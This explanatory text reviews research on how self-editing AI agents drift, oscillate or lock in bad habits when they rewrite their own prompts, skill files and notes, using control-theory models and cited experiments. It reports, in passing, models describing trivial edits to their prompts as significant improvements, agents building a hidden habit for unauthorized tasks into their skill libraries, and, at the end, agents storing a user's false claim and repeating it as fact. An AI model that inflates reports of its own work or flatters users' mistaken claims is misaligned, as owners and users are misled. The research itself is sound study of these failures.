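The agents might have done worse for some other reason, such as clumsier wording. Guo and colleagues tested this by restoring lost items to the files from round 30. They first removed weakened or altered versions of those items so that the restored text would not contradict the rest of the file. They then made three versions of each file, one with the lost items outside the prior restored, one with the other lost items restored, and one with all the lost items restored.

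| Benchmark | Original file | After 30 rewrites | Items outside the prior restored | Other lost items restored | All lost items restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SkillsBench | 40.2% | 25.7% | 34.5% | 30.1% | 35.8% |
| Logic questions | 86.2% | 71.4% | 80.4% | 75.0% | 80.6% |
| Medical calculations | 89.7% | 78.7% | 83.1% | 80.0% | 84.4% |

On SkillsBench, restoring the items outside the prior recovered 8.8 of the 14.6 lost points, twice as much as restoring the other items. Restoring all the items added little more, so the gain did not come simply from a longer file.

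In a second experiment, the researchers deleted about a quarter of each original file, removing either only items outside the prior or the same number of words from the rest. Deleting the items outside the prior lowered the average pass rate by 4.6 points, while deleting the other text raised it by 0.6. This result agrees with the restoration experiment but is weaker evidence, because the test used two models and one attempt per task.

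The finding also led to a method called SkillDiff, which leaves the expert's wording unchanged. It compares the original file with the model's ten versions and adds a bold tag to every item, except headings, that appears in none of them. It also adds a note at the top, asking the agent to follow the tagged items as written instead of replacing them with a generic approach. Files received an average of 31 tags.

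SkillDiff raised the SkillsBench pass rate by an average of 4.8 points, and all six models improved. GPT-5.6-Luna's gain of 12.6 points was almost half of the total. The other gains ranged from 1.1 points, or one task, to 5.7. Repeated runs of GPT-5.6-Luna with the same files had a standard deviation of about four points, so most of the individual gains could be due to chance, although it would be unusual for all six models to improve by chance. An owner could use the same comparison to find passages an editor should leave alone. Guo and colleagues suggest this safeguard but did not test it.

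Rewriting can lose detail even when feedback guides it, and Guo and colleagues cite *Agentic Context Engineering* (October 2025) as evidence. In that paper, Zhang, Hu and colleagues describe the collapse of a playbook, a file of strategies that an agent had accumulated from earlier tasks. To prevent this, they update the file in small increments.

### Models that stop and models that keep elaborating

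An agent with no evidence that its instructions need changing should leave them alone. *When LLMs Modify Themselves* (Stroganov, 2026) tested whether models do this. Each of six models, released in 2024 and 2025, started with an empty system prompt. In each round, the model could draft a new prompt, try it in test conversations, and either adopt it or declare that no further change was worthwhile.

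In one third of the 54 runs, the model's task was to make a better version of itself. In another third it was to make itself happier, and in the rest the model had no set goal. Each combination of conditions had three runs, and most runs had a limit of 20 rounds. No users took part, and each model chose its own tests and judged the results.

| Model | Runs in which it chose to stop | Drafts it rejected |
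|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 9 of 9 | 71.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 9 of 9 | 68.2% |
| Grok-4 | 6 of 9 | 18.1% |
| GPT-5.1 | 4 of 9 | 15.8% |
| Gemini-3 Pro | 2 of 9 | 43.8% |
| GPT-4o | 1 of 9 | 3.6% |

Models also stopped less often when the task was to improve, in 7 of 18 runs compared with 15 of 18 with no goal. A deployed editor usually has instructions to improve something, and one that runs daily starts again the next day even if it stops.

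Models that kept revising their prompts did so in different ways. Stroganov let one GPT-4o run continue to version 101, and it still hadn't stopped. The prompt stayed at roughly 200 to 300 words, but in a typical round about 30% of its distinct words were new. One edit replaced "Enhanced" with "Unbounded" and "Innovative" with "Pioneering" but kept the same eight sections, and GPT-4o described the result as a significant improvement. Grok-4 added "health literacy" to a list and called that "a genuine step forward". GPT-5.1's prompts grew from about 800 to 2,400 words when it tried to improve itself.

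Stroganov ran a blind audit to check whether the edits made in the improvement runs were improvements. For a sample of edits, he had the model answer one of its own test questions under the old prompt and again under the new one. The same model, using the old prompt, then chose the better answer without knowing which prompt had produced each. It judged each pair in both orders, and Stroganov counted a preference only if it was the same both times.

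| Model | Comparisons | New prompt better | Old prompt better | No consistent preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 10 | 7 | 1 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 8 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Grok-4 | 20 | 4 | 4 | 12 |
| GPT-5.1 | 18 | 3 | 8 | 7 |
| GPT-4o | 20 | 0 | 0 | 20 |

The two Claude models won mostly with their first edit, which replaced an empty prompt. Their six comparisons between later versions split evenly among the three outcomes. GPT-5.1's later versions often lost because their answers had become wordier and less concrete.

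GPT-4o's row needs a more cautious reading because its choice changed with the order of the answers all 20 times. A judge that always picked the first answer would produce the same result. The audit therefore shows that GPT-4o could not reliably tell its versions apart, but it does not show that they were equally good. Stroganov acknowledges that the audit did not check any of the models' verdicts against an outside standard.

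The models also treated single test conversations as conclusive. They wrote 631 notes while trying to improve, but never considered in any of them that a difference between two versions might be due to chance. An editor with this habit could adopt a change because of one lucky test, even though detecting a modest improvement can take more than a thousand ratings.

### A fixed pull instead of a push

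Drift in a controller and drift in a skill file have different causes. Disturbances shift a controller's estimates, and nothing corrects them in directions the data do not test, so they may end up anywhere the designer allows. In the experiments by Guo and colleagues, the rewritten files all moved towards the kind of text the model would have written by itself.

The researchers measured this movement by comparing the words in each file, giving more weight to distinctive terms. On their scale, the model's own ten files are 1 apart on average. The experts' files started 1.37 from the model's. That distance fell to 1.19 after five rewrites and was 1.22 after thirty, so the experts' files moved only partway toward the model's.

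A small change to the formula for the asking rate shows how such a pull competes with feedback. Let p be the rate at which the agent would ask if the model wrote its instructions from scratch, and suppose each edit closes a fraction k of the gap between the current rate and p:

a(t+1) = a(t) + g × (a* − a(t)) + k × (p − a(t))

The rate of asking questions settles at (g a* + k p)/(g + k). Suppose the user wants questions on 20% of tasks (a*), the model's own habit is 50% (p), and each edit closes 5% of the gap to that habit (k = 0.05). If feedback closes a fifth of the gap to the user's preference at every edit (g = 0.2), the rate settles at 26%. If only one edit in twenty has feedback behind it, the average g is 0.01 and the rate settles at 45%. If the editor runs only when feedback arrives, the rate settles at 26% however rare the feedback is, because every edit that pulls the rate toward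 the model's habit also includes feedback. By this reasoning, frequent edits without feedback do more harm than infrequent feedback by itself.

The formula is too simple because it represents behavior with a single number, so it can't capture any decline after that number settles. Between the fifth and thirtieth rewrites, the skill files' average distance from the model's own files barely changed, but the SkillsBench pass rate fell by another 3.7 points. A file can lose the one command that a task depends on without looking much different overall. An owner who monitors only the similarity between versions could conclude that the instructions have settled while they are still getting worse.

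Rewriting does not always settle, even by this measure. In *Geometric Dynamics of Agentic Loops in Large Language Models*, Tacheny (2025) had a small model, DeepSeek-R1 8B, rewrite one sentence about music 50 times. When the model was told to make the sentence slightly more natural and keep its meaning, successive versions stayed close together, and their similarity to the original settled at about 0.75 (1 means identical). When it was told to summarize the sentence and negate its main idea, the text kept drifting, and its similarity to the original was mostly below 0.2.

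The difference came from the instruction, since the model and starting sentence were the same. But Tacheny used only one sentence and no agent, so the result shows that both patterns can occur, not how often they do. Even the loop that settled did so at a distance from the original sentence, despite the instruction to preserve its meaning exactly.

### Have agents shown a burst?

Neither Guo and colleagues nor Stroganov reports a burst of the kind Anderson described, and their experiments were not designed to produce one. A burst starts with a long period of good performance and ends when the failure supplies information that corrects the settings. The rewritten skill files did worse from the first round, and the models that rewrote them never saw how their agents performed. Stroganov's models did run tests, but they chose the tests themselves, and no change in outside tasks could expose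 a hidden fault. The collapse of a playbook is a loss of text, which can happen without any hidden drift beforehand.

Wang and colleagues' experiments on unauthorized tasks came closer. The agents built a habit into their skill libraries that stayed hidden until the user's requests changed. But the researchers had frozen the skills before testing, so the agents could not revise them after failing.

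Tsakalis's simulation suggests a way to look for a complete burst. Researchers could give an agent a narrow range of tasks for several weeks while its editor keeps running, then widen the range and let complaints reach the editor again. A separate set of tasks, hidden from the editor, would show whether the agent's behavior changed during the quiet weeks. A burst would appear as a decline on the hidden tasks, followed by a sudden rise in complaints and then a recovery.

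## Oscillation from large, late or conflicting corrections

An agent that gets plenty of feedback may still fail to settle if its editor corrects too much, acts on old complaints, or follows users who disagree with each other.

The agent's error e is its asking rate minus the rate the user wants. The formula for the asking rate becomes e(t+1) = (1 − g) e(t), so the error shrinks toward zero if the gain g is below 2, and does so without oscillating if g is at most 1.

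### Feedback that arrives late

That formula assumes the editor responds to the work the agent is doing now. But a proposed edit may wait for review while the agent keeps using the old instructions, and users may notice a mistake only days later. If feedback is one round late, each edit corrects the previous error instead of the current one:

e(t+1) = e(t) − g e(t−1)

Solutions of the form e(t) = zᵗ satisfy z² − z + g = 0, so z = (1 ± √(1 − 4g))/2. Up to g = 1/4, both values of z are real and the error shrinks without oscillating. Above 1/4, they are complex and the error swings back and forth across zero. Both values of z then have magnitude √g, so the swings shrink if g is below 1 and grow if it is above 1.

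Suppose a user wants questions on 20% of tasks and the agent has been asking on 40%.

| Edits so far | g = 0.25 | g = 0.5 | g = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| 1 | 35% | 30% | 20% |
| 2 | 30% | 20% | 0% |
| 3 | 26% | 15% | 0% |
| 4 | 24% | 15% | 20% |
| 5 | 22% | 17.5% | 40% |
| 6 | 21% | 20% | 40% |

If feedback arrived immediately, a gain of 1 would remove the whole error in one edit. When feedback arrives late, the editor lowers the rate from 40% to the 20% target, then reads complaints about the old 40% rate and lowers it again, to 0%. The rate keeps swinging between 0% and 40%.

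Longer delays lower the limits on g. When feedback is d rounds late, the rate approaches its target without swinging if g is at most dᵈ/(d+1)ᵈ⁺¹. Above that, the rate swings around the target, but the swings die away as long as g is below 2 sin(π/(4d + 2)).

| Rounds of delay | No swings up to | Swings die away below |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.15 | 0.62 |
| 7 | 0.05 | 0.21 |

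An editor that runs every day on week-old complaints should therefore close only about 5% of the gap in each run. It could move faster if each complaint were labeled with the version of the instructions it referred to, because the editor could then skip complaints about behavior it had already changed.

A real editor has no fixed gain, so these limits cannot be used as its settings. Some prompt-editing methods treat a model's written criticism as a gradient, which in numerical optimization gives the direction to move and how steeply the result will change. Melcer, Chen and colleagues (2025) found in *Textual Gradients are a Flawed Metaphor for Automatic Prompt Optimization* that such methods often improve performance, but that the gradient analogy does not accurately explain how they behave.

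A written correction can also be too broad. *Harness Evolution as Learning* (Gan, Gong and Liu, 2026) describes a case where a user points out a missing signature, and the agent records a requirement for the full name and an extra rule about politeness. The case is an illustration rather than a measurement, but it shows how one complaint can produce changes that lead to the next.

In the linear formulas, swings either die away or grow, except exactly at the limit, but adaptive controllers can repeat a cycle indefinitely. España and Praly (1993), in *On the Global Dynamics of Adaptive Systems*, analyzed a controller with one adjustable setting and a constant disturbance, such as a slightly misaligned valve might cause. The setting could drift and the output could burst repeatedly, as in Anderson's example. With only one setting to learn, any constant nonzero target provides persistent excitation,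 but the cycle could still continue if the target was too small compared with the disturbance. They mention chaos only in passing, in connection with extreme sensitivity to starting conditions.

### Feedback that gives only a direction

A complaint such as "You ask too many questions" indicates which way the editor should move the asking rate but not how far. If the editor changes the rate by 8 percentage points after each complaint, a rate that starts at 40% falls to 32%, 24% and 16%, rises back to 24%, and then alternates between 16% and 24% for as long as the user keeps complaining. If the complaints arrive one round late, the rate cycles between 8% and 32%, a swing three times as wide.

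The cycle ends if the steps shrink over time, as the self-tuning regulator's do, although the agent then adapts slowly when the user's wishes change. It also ends if the user tolerates a range at least as wide as the step. For example, a user who accepts anything from 15% to 25% stops complaining at 24%. Control engineers build the same tolerance into a controller by adding a *dead zone*, a range within which it ignores errors. España and Praly studied dead zones as a way to prevent bursts.

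Pythia, a prompt-editing system that researchers at Massachusetts General Hospital tested on clinical notes, also corrects in one direction at a time. A language model uses the prompt to decide whether each note records a symptom. If the prompt misses too many real cases, Pythia rewrites it to catch more, and if the prompt raises too many false alarms, Pythia makes it stricter.

In *Optimization Instability in Autonomous Agentic Workflows for Clinical Symptom Detection*, Cagan, Fard and colleagues (2026) ran this loop for seven rounds on each of three symptoms, starting from prompts that contained only the symptom's name. Clinicians had labeled all 400 notes, so the feedback was far more complete than user ratings would be. Half the notes were used to guide the edits and half to test the results.

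For "brain fog", a symptom of Long COVID, the share of cases that the prompt found in the test notes swung between all and none. It found none in rounds 3 and 6, but its accuracy in those rounds was still 95 to 97% because only 3% of the notes recorded brain fog. Accuracy would hide the same failure in an agent that should sometimes ask the user a question. If only 3% of tasks needed one, an agent that never asked would be right about whether to ask 97% of the time.

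F1 is a better measure here. It combines the share of real cases found with the share of flagged notes that are real cases, and a perfect score is 1.

| Symptom | Share of notes | F1 in round 1 | F1 in round 7 | F1 with guiding agent | F1 with selector agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain fog | 3% | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.00 | 0.25 |
| Chest pain | 12% | 0.72 | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.72 |
| Shortness of breath | 23% | 0.75 | 0.41 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

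The last two columns show the remedies that Cagan and colleagues tried. The *guiding agent* watched the scores and ordered a change of approach whenever a round brought no improvement. On brain fog, it raised F1 to 0.47 on the notes that guided the edits, but the resulting prompt scored zero on the test notes. Their paper, *Optimization Instability in Autonomous Agents* (Massachusetts General Hospital, 2026), states that this agent intensified the swings, but also reports smaller swings on the notes that guided the edits, along with overfitting to those notes.

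The *selector agent* let all seven rounds finish and then chose the prompt with the best F1 on the notes that had guided the edits. It prevented the collapse, but only by choosing the round 1 prompt for all three symptoms and discarding all later revisions. These included the best brain fog prompt, which came in round 2 and scored 0.44 on the test notes.

The swings happened even though Pythia still had a safeguard without these agents. When F1 fell from one round to the next, Pythia returned to the previous prompt and used the failed one as an example of what to avoid.

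Cagan and colleagues conclude that rarer symptoms make the loop less stable. The final scores don't fit that pattern neatly, since F1 fell by 45% for shortness of breath but only 17% for the less common chest pain. Only about six of the 200 test notes were cases of brain fog, so a few notes could account for much of the movement in its score. The experiment shows that repeated correction can make a prompt worse, but seven rounds are too few to distinguish a growing oscillation from chance.

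### How much evidence each edit uses

Ratings also vary for reasons unrelated to the agent's work, and an editor with a high gain follows that variation. Suppose each edit responds to the average of n ratings, and the asking rate that a single rating implies is off by a random amount with standard deviation σ. The asking rate then never settles exactly, but keeps varying around its target with a standard deviation of

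σ × √(g / (n(2 − g)))

If σ is 20 points and g is 1, that is 20 points when each edit uses one rating and about 9 when it uses five. Halving the gain as well reduces it to about 5. But an editor that waits for five ratings acts less often and on older evidence, so delay becomes a problem again.

Experiments with language models only partly match this formula, which predicts that larger batches of evidence always produce steadier instructions. In *Understanding the Challenges in Iterative Generative Optimization with LLMs*, Nie, Daull and colleagues (2026) had a model improve a prompt and the code that extracted its answers, using one, three or five examples per edit. They tested eight reasoning tasks three times each, with automatic scoring. Larger batches often improved accuracy faster at first, but accuracy could then level off. Single examples gave noisier progress that sometimes continued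 for longer.

| Task | One example per edit | Three | Five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommending films | 88.9% | 68.3% | 81.0% |
| Recognizing geometric shapes | 34.3% | 38.9% | 20.0% |
| Understanding causes | 37.5% | 40.8% | 53.1% |
| Average of all eight tasks | 37.4% | 32.4% | 35.7% |

One example per edit gave the best final accuracy on three tasks, three examples on another three, and five on the remaining two. All runs had the same number of edits, so those with five examples per edit used five times as many examples as those with one, but their accuracy was slightly lower on average.

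Nie and colleagues also had Claude Sonnet 5 rewrite the program around a command-line agent after seeing 1, 5 or 35 of the agent's tasks. They tested each batch size with two starting programs and three lengths of record per task. On average across those six combinations, the agent solved 46.7% of test tasks when each edit used one task and 56.7% when it used 5 or 35. On a second benchmark, the averages were 20.0%, 24.4% and 25.6%. These results support waiting for more than one case, but each benchmark had only 15 test tasks, so the differences amount to one or two tasks.

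More detail about each case did not reliably help either. With one of the starting programs and five tasks per edit, the agent solved 80% of test tasks when the editor was given half of each record, but 40% when it was given the full records. In a separate experiment on eight Atari games, editing a game-playing program after a single move worked better in four games, and waiting for a longer stretch of play worked better in the other four.

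An edit that responds only to recent failures can delete an instruction that was preventing other failures. *Stabilizing Black-Box Prompt Optimization with Textual Regularization and Signal Aggregation* (2025) describes "remove-and-rediscover cycles", in which the editor deletes a useful instruction and later has to learn it again. The paper proposes having a model examine successful work and list the parts of the prompt to keep.

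*STEVE* (2026) reports a similar pattern. One round of editing based on failures greatly improved a prompt, but repeated rounds on hard examples eventually made it worse. Edits based on correct answers behaved more like random changes. The method therefore bases its edits on failures, but tests each new prompt on a separate sample to check that earlier abilities remain.

### Two users and one set of instructions

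When users disagree, even accurate and prompt feedback can keep the instructions moving. Suppose one user wants questions on 10% of tasks and another wants them on 50%. They share an agent and complain in turn, and each edit closes half the gap to the latest user's preference. The asking rate ends up alternating between 23.3% and 36.7%. In general, the width of the swing is

40 points × g / (2 − g)

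At a gain of 1, the rate jumps between 10% and 50%. A very small gain keeps it near 30%, which looks stable, but neither user gets what they want. An editor that weighed all complaints together would settle on an average weighted toward whoever complained more. If the first user complained three times as often as the second, the rate would settle at 20%.

Separate instructions for each user would remove this conflict. *Who Remembers What?* (2026) reports that most memory systems for agents fix by design who can read a stored memory. Some serve a single user, while others pool experience from several independent users. Warp's Buzz has one set of skill files for a whole team, so feedback from teammates with different tastes could change those files back and forth.

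Different tasks can also lead to conflicting changes in shared instructions. Chen and colleagues found that under GEPA, the agent asked questions more often over 50 tasks with missing details, then less often over the next 50, which included every detail. They used automatic checks to score the experiment, which compared GEPA and Meta-Harness with ReasoningBank, a method that leaves the prompt unchanged. ReasoningBank stores a note after each task and shows the agent the note from the most similar earlier task.

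The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, from starting levels of 53.8% on tasks with missing details and 77.3% on tasks with every detail.

| Method | Missing details, after 50 tasks | Missing details, after 100 | Every detail, after 50 | Every detail, after 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReasoningBank | +12.5 | +4.5 | −1.5 | +4.5 |
| GEPA | +15.5 | +2.5 | +1.3 | +6.5 |
| Meta-Harness | +9.5 | +11.5 | −1.0 | −2.0 |

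GEPA gained the most from the first half, 15.5 points, but then lost 13 of them. Meta-Harness lost nothing but failed to learn the second half. Its validation gate had rejected at least half of the proposed edits. When Chen and colleagues removed the gate, Meta-Harness's average loss on the kind of task it was not training on rose from 0.5 to 5.5 points.

ReasoningBank lost 8 points without overwriting anything. Its search barely distinguished requests that included the necessary details from requests that lacked them, so by the end, in 52% of the tasks that required a question, it retrieved a note from the half that had penalized questions.

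The losses were very different when the same switch came at the end of a longer stream, after 100 database tasks. On the tasks with missing details, ReasoningBank lost 1.2 points, GEPA lost 2.0 and Meta-Harness lost 10.2. Meta-Harness had held up best in the short stream, so neither stream gives a reliable ranking of the methods.

Both streams also switch only once. They show that new feedback can reverse an earlier lesson, but oscillation would require the tasks to switch back, perhaps several times. After a few reversals, an editor might learn to ask only when a necessary detail is missing, which satisfies both kinds of task. That rule is hard to find when feedback first only rewards questions and then only penalizes them.

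Mixing the tasks together lets the editor see both kinds of feedback throughout, but it did not reliably help when Chen and colleagues tried it with the four kinds of task from the longer stream. GEPA's average gain fell from 5.8 points to 0.9, and it ended below its starting accuracy on both sets of database tasks. Instructions for one database shrank from 37% of the editable text to 5.8%, while those for the other grew from nothing to 22.8%. Meta-Harness did slightly better with mixed tasks, gaining 1.9 points on average instead of 0.8.

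### When the agent changes its users

So far we have assumed that users' wishes are fixed, but they change in response to the agent's behavior. These changes can make the loop unstable even if the editor does exactly what users ask.

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, studied this problem for models that predict. A bank might judge an applicant risky and charge a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. If the bank keeps retraining its model on the latest results, each version learns from a population that the previous version has changed. Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining settles on a single stable model if

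ε < γ/β

- ε is the population's *sensitivity*, the most that the data can shift for each unit of change in the model's settings.
- γ is the least curvature of the loss, which is the penalty for errors. A larger γ means that the penalty rises more steeply away from the best settings, so the data pin those settings down more firmly.
- β is the most that the slope of the loss can change for each unit of change in the settings or the data. If it is large, a small shift in the population can greatly change what the model learns.

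Each retraining multiplies the distance from the stable model by at most εβ/γ, so the distance shrinks every time if εβ/γ is below 1. If it is above 1, retraining may or may not settle.

If the asking agent's loss is the squared gap between its asking rate and the rate users want, β and γ are both 2 and the condition is ε < 1. Suppose questions tire users, so that each percentage point added to the asking rate lowers the rate they want by 1.2 points, and the two rates match at 20%. If the agent starts at 25% and each edit sets the rate to what users currently want, the rate goes to 14%, then 27.2%, then 11.4%, and the swings keep growing.

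A lower gain fixes this case. If each edit closes only half the gap, the rate goes from 25% to 19.5% and then to almost exactly 20%. If users instead get used to questions, so that each extra point makes them want 1.2 points more, full corrections raise the rate from 25% to 26% and then 27.2%, and closing half the gap only slows the climb.

Users may also change their minds abruptly. In one of Perdomo and colleagues' examples, the outcome is 0 if the model predicts at least one half and 1 if it predicts less. Retraining then alternates between predicting 1 and 0 forever, although always predicting one half would have the lowest loss. An agent would alternate in the same way if its users wanted no questions when it asked them on more than half of its tasks, but wanted a question on every task when it asked on fewer than half.

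Another example uses a linear loss, which has no curvature and so no minimum inside the allowed range. Retraining then jumps between the two ends of that range, however weakly the population responds. *Performative Prediction* treats this as proof that convergence needs curvature, but *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) shows that retraining can converge without it under a different assumption about how the population responds.

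Nobody can yet check the condition for a self-editing agent, because text has no natural unit of change for measuring ε. The theorem also assumes that deploying the same model twice produces the same population both times. This may not hold for users, because they remember how an agent used to behave. Someone who has just had a week of needless questions may judge the next question more harshly than a new user would.

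## How a bad habit becomes permanent

An agent can keep a bad habit permanently because it receives no ratings for ways of working it never tries. Economists and control theorists call this *incomplete learning*. Rothschild introduced the term in 1974 for a decision maker who never identifies the best option. *On Incomplete Learning and Certainty-Equivalence Control* (Keskin and Zeevi, 2017) uses it for a controller whose estimates converge to a false value.

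### One unlucky rating

Suppose an agent has two versions of its instructions. Users approve of 60% of the work it does under version A and 70% under version B. The agent collects one rating for each version, and from then on always uses the one with the higher average rating.

| First rating of A | First rating of B | Probability | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval | Rejection | 0.6 × 0.3 = 18% | A for good |
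| Rejection | Approval | 0.4 × 0.7 = 28% | B for good |
| Approval | Approval | 0.6 × 0.7 = 42% | A tie that either version may win |
| Rejection | Rejection | 0.4 × 0.3 = 12% | The next version to earn an approval wins for good |

In the first row, A's average falls from 100% towards 60% as complaints come in, while B's stays at zero. A's average can never reach zero because it includes one approval, so the agent never tries B again, however many complaints A receives.

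The full risk is higher than 18%. If the agent breaks ties at random, A wins the last row with probability 0.6/(0.6 + 0.7), or 46%, which adds 5.5 percentage points. Some runs that begin with two approvals also end with A.

The agent can abandon B forever only if B's average is below 60%, A's true rate. If B's average had stopped at 65%, A's average would eventually have dropped below it and the agent would have gone back to B. Collecting more ratings at the start reduces the risk slowly. After 20 ratings, B's average still has an 11% chance of being below 60%.

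An editor that deletes a passage after a single complaint comes close to following this rule, because users can no longer rate the deleted wording. No deployed editor follows it exactly.

### A false model that fits the data

Borkar and Varaiya (1979), in *Adaptive control of Markov chains, I*, studied the problem in a more general form. A controlled Markov chain moves between states with probabilities that depend only on the present state and the action taken. Their controller has a finite list of candidate models, and each model α comes with a rule φ(α) for choosing actions. At every step, the controller picks the model that makes the data so far most likely, then follows that model's rule. Borkar and Varaiya proved that the choice of model converges to some α* for which

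P(next state | state, φ(α*); α*) = P(next state | state, φ(α*); true model)

The final model is correct about the actions its rule selects, but it may be wrong about all the others. *Optimistic World Models* (2026) describes this pair of model and rule as self-consistent but suboptimal.

A small hypothetical chain shows how this happens. After each task, the user is either content or annoyed, and the agent either asks before acting or acts alone.

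| | True model | False model |
|---|---|---|
| User content after the agent asks | 60% | 60% |
| User content after the agent acts alone | 90% | 30% |

The agent starts by acting alone, which is the right choice. In 10% of cases, its first action annoys the user. That outcome has a probability of 70% under the false model and only 10% under the true one, so the agent adopts the false model and starts asking. Both models make the same prediction about asking, so later outcomes can't show the agent which model is true. Including cases where the bad luck comes later, the agent ends up asking forever about 22% of the time, and its users are then content 60% of the time instead of 90%.

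If the false model predicted 50% after a question instead of 60%, the agent would gradually discover the error as it asked questions. *Reward Biased Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Reinforcement Learning* (Mete, Singh and colleagues, 2020) recounts that Mandl proved a more general result in 1974. He showed that the estimates converge to the truth if every two candidate models make different predictions for every action in every state. The paper calls this condition restrictive, and even the choice between versions A and B doesn't meet it, because using A reveals nothing about B.

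They also explain why the error has a direction, which Kumar and Becker noticed in 1982. Write J*(m) for the best long-run reward possible if model m were true. The final model predicts correctly what its own rule earns, so J*(α*) is the reward the controller actually receives. No rule can earn more than the true optimum, so

J*(α*) ≤ J*(true model)

A controller that has stopped learning can therefore underestimate what is possible but never overestimate it. In the invented chain, the best attainable result is 60% according to the agent's model, but 90% in reality. The agent tries actions it overrates and so discovers its error, but it avoids actions it underrates, so those errors persist. If this also applies to written instructions, an owner looking for outdated habits should start with the prohibitions. An agent may follow "Never send the draft without approval" for years because of one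 bad afternoon, whereas acting on "clients love long emails" would soon bring complaints.

### When least squares stops learning

The self-tuning regulator described earlier settled on a false estimate and still controlled the system perfectly, because its only task was to hold the output at zero. A false estimate is no longer harmless when control itself is penalized. *Augmented RBMLE-UCB Approach for Adaptive Control of Linear Quadratic Systems* (2022) describes the problem for linear systems with squared penalties on both deviations and controls. As the estimates converge, the controller's rule stops changing, and the controller can then learn from the data only how the system behaves under that one rule.

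For example, let y be the current deviation and u the controller's action, and let the next deviation be ay + bu plus noise, with a and b both 1. The controller minimizes the expected square of the next deviation plus the square of u. The best rule is u = −ky with k = ab/(b² + 1), which gives k = 0.5. If the controller instead estimates a as 0.85 and b as 0.25, it uses k = 0.2 and predicts that 0.85 − 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.8 of each deviation will remain, apart from noise. The true fraction is also 0.8, since 1 − 0.2 = 0.8. The false estimates therefore fit the data perfectly, but the minimized sum, excluding noise, is 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68 per unit of squared deviation, which is 36% more than the 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.50 under the best rule.

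Anderson and Taylor had conjectured in 1976, from simulations, that a controller that keeps re-estimating by least squares will find the right control. Lai and Robbins disproved this in 1982 with a case in which the controls can converge to the edge of their allowed range. Keskin and Zeevi show that the edge is not essential. In their basic model, the response to a control x is

y = θ x + noise

and the controller estimates θ by Σxy/Σx². It then sets the next control by a rule that depends on the estimate. A control of zero produces a response that is pure noise and leaves the estimate unchanged.

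In one example, θ is 2.5, the noise has a standard deviation of 3, the first control is 1, and each later control is the current estimate of θ minus 1. The ideal control is therefore 1.5. Suppose the first response is 1.01, only half a standard deviation below average. The estimate is then 1.01, so the next control is 0.01. At that setting, even noise of 3 moves the estimate by only 0.03, so the following control will probably be tiny too. Of 2,000 simulated runs, 20% had converged to the false estimate of 1 by step 10,000 and were still close to it at step 30,000.

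Keskin and Zeevi proved that such a trap has a positive probability in this model for every true θ other than the false resting point. The proof assumes normally distributed noise, no limits on the estimate, and a control rule that only rises or only falls as the estimate increases. If the designer can exclude the resting point in advance, the estimate converges to the truth with certainty. For instance, a designer who knows that θ is at least 1.5 would never use a control below 0.5, so informative data would keep arriving.

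Limited memory can also help the controller escape a false estimate. When Σx² includes all the data, early observations hold the estimate in place after the controls have become tiny. If the controller instead uses only a recent window in which every control is close to zero, noise dominates the estimate and moves it away from the false value. Keskin and Zeevi proved that choosing the window adaptively prevents incomplete learning in a fairly general class of systems, without deliberate experiments. By analogy, an agent that forgot B's single rejection would try B again. Forgetting can also make a controller overreact to the next measurement after a quiet period, so the window has to be chosen carefully.

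Sellers can also fall into this trap. Den Boer and Zwart (2014) show in *Simultaneously Learning and Optimizing Using Controlled Variance Pricing* that a seller who always charges the price that looks best on current estimates may never learn the best price.

Stopping early is sometimes reasonable, however. *Controlling a Stochastic Process with Unknown Parameters* (1988) shows that when a decision maker can give up some reward now for information that may be useful later, the best strategy in some cases leaves the truth undiscovered. McLennan and a coauthor show that if a shortsighted decision maker can fall into what they call a learning trap, so can one who values experiments but cares little enough about the future. An owner who needs an agent for one week may sensibly tolerate a habit that would be worth correcting if the agent were needed for a year.

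### When users leave or adapt

These theorems assume that the system stays the same while the controller learns, but users can respond to a bad habit in ways that hide it further. The two effects below are inferred from the structure of the loop, and the numbers are invented.

A bad habit can become permanent if the users who dislike it leave. Suppose half of an agent's 100 users want brief reports and half want detailed ones. Brief reports satisfy the users who want brevity 90% of the time and those who want detail 30% of the time, for an average of 60%. Detailed reports satisfy them 50% and 90% of the time, for an average of 70%. If the agent gets stuck on brief reports and 40 of the users who want detail leave, brief reports will satisfy the remaining 60 users 80% of the time on average, while detailed ones would satisfy them only 57% of the time. The agent would then get lower ratings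 if it switched to detailed reports.

| | Approval of brief reports | Approval of detailed reports |
|---|---|---|
| All 100 users | 60% | 70% |
| The 60 who remain | 80% | 57% |

Approval has risen by 20 points although the agent's work is the same. Even a fair trial of the two styles would now favor brief reports. The owner could discover the mistake only by asking the people who left, or by counting users as well as ratings.

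Other users may stay but change what they ask for. If a fifth of one user's tasks involve charts, and she approves of 20% of the charts and 80% of everything else, overall approval is 68%. Once she starts making the charts herself, approval rises to 80% and the log gains no new evidence about charts, so any bad instruction on how to draw them goes uncorrected. Similarly, a user who gets needless questions might add "don't ask me anything" to every request, which would stop the questions without producing a complaint about the instruction that causes them.

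### How a remark becomes a rule

Mao and colleagues measured in the most detail how a mistaken idea gets into an agent's notes and affects later work. Their benchmark has 1,600 tasks, which they ran with sixteen models on both Hermes-Agent and OpenClaw. In each task, a scripted user makes a claim during a five-turn chat. In a new chat, the agent then answers three questions that do not mention the claim, and it can draw only on its notes.

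In one task, the user insists that throwing things away is never right and recommends a method called "Sentimental Archiving". The agent records this as the user's preference. When the agent is later asked to draft a decluttering guide for new clients, it tells them to catalog every item using that method.

Mao and colleagues call this *persistent sycophancy*. Their main measure, downstream failure, averages four kinds of reliance on the claim, such as siding with it or treating it as fact. A run fails on one kind if a judge model scores any of the three answers at least 3 out of 5. The judge's scores were within one point of human labels on 88% of answers, but a one-point difference can decide whether a run fails.

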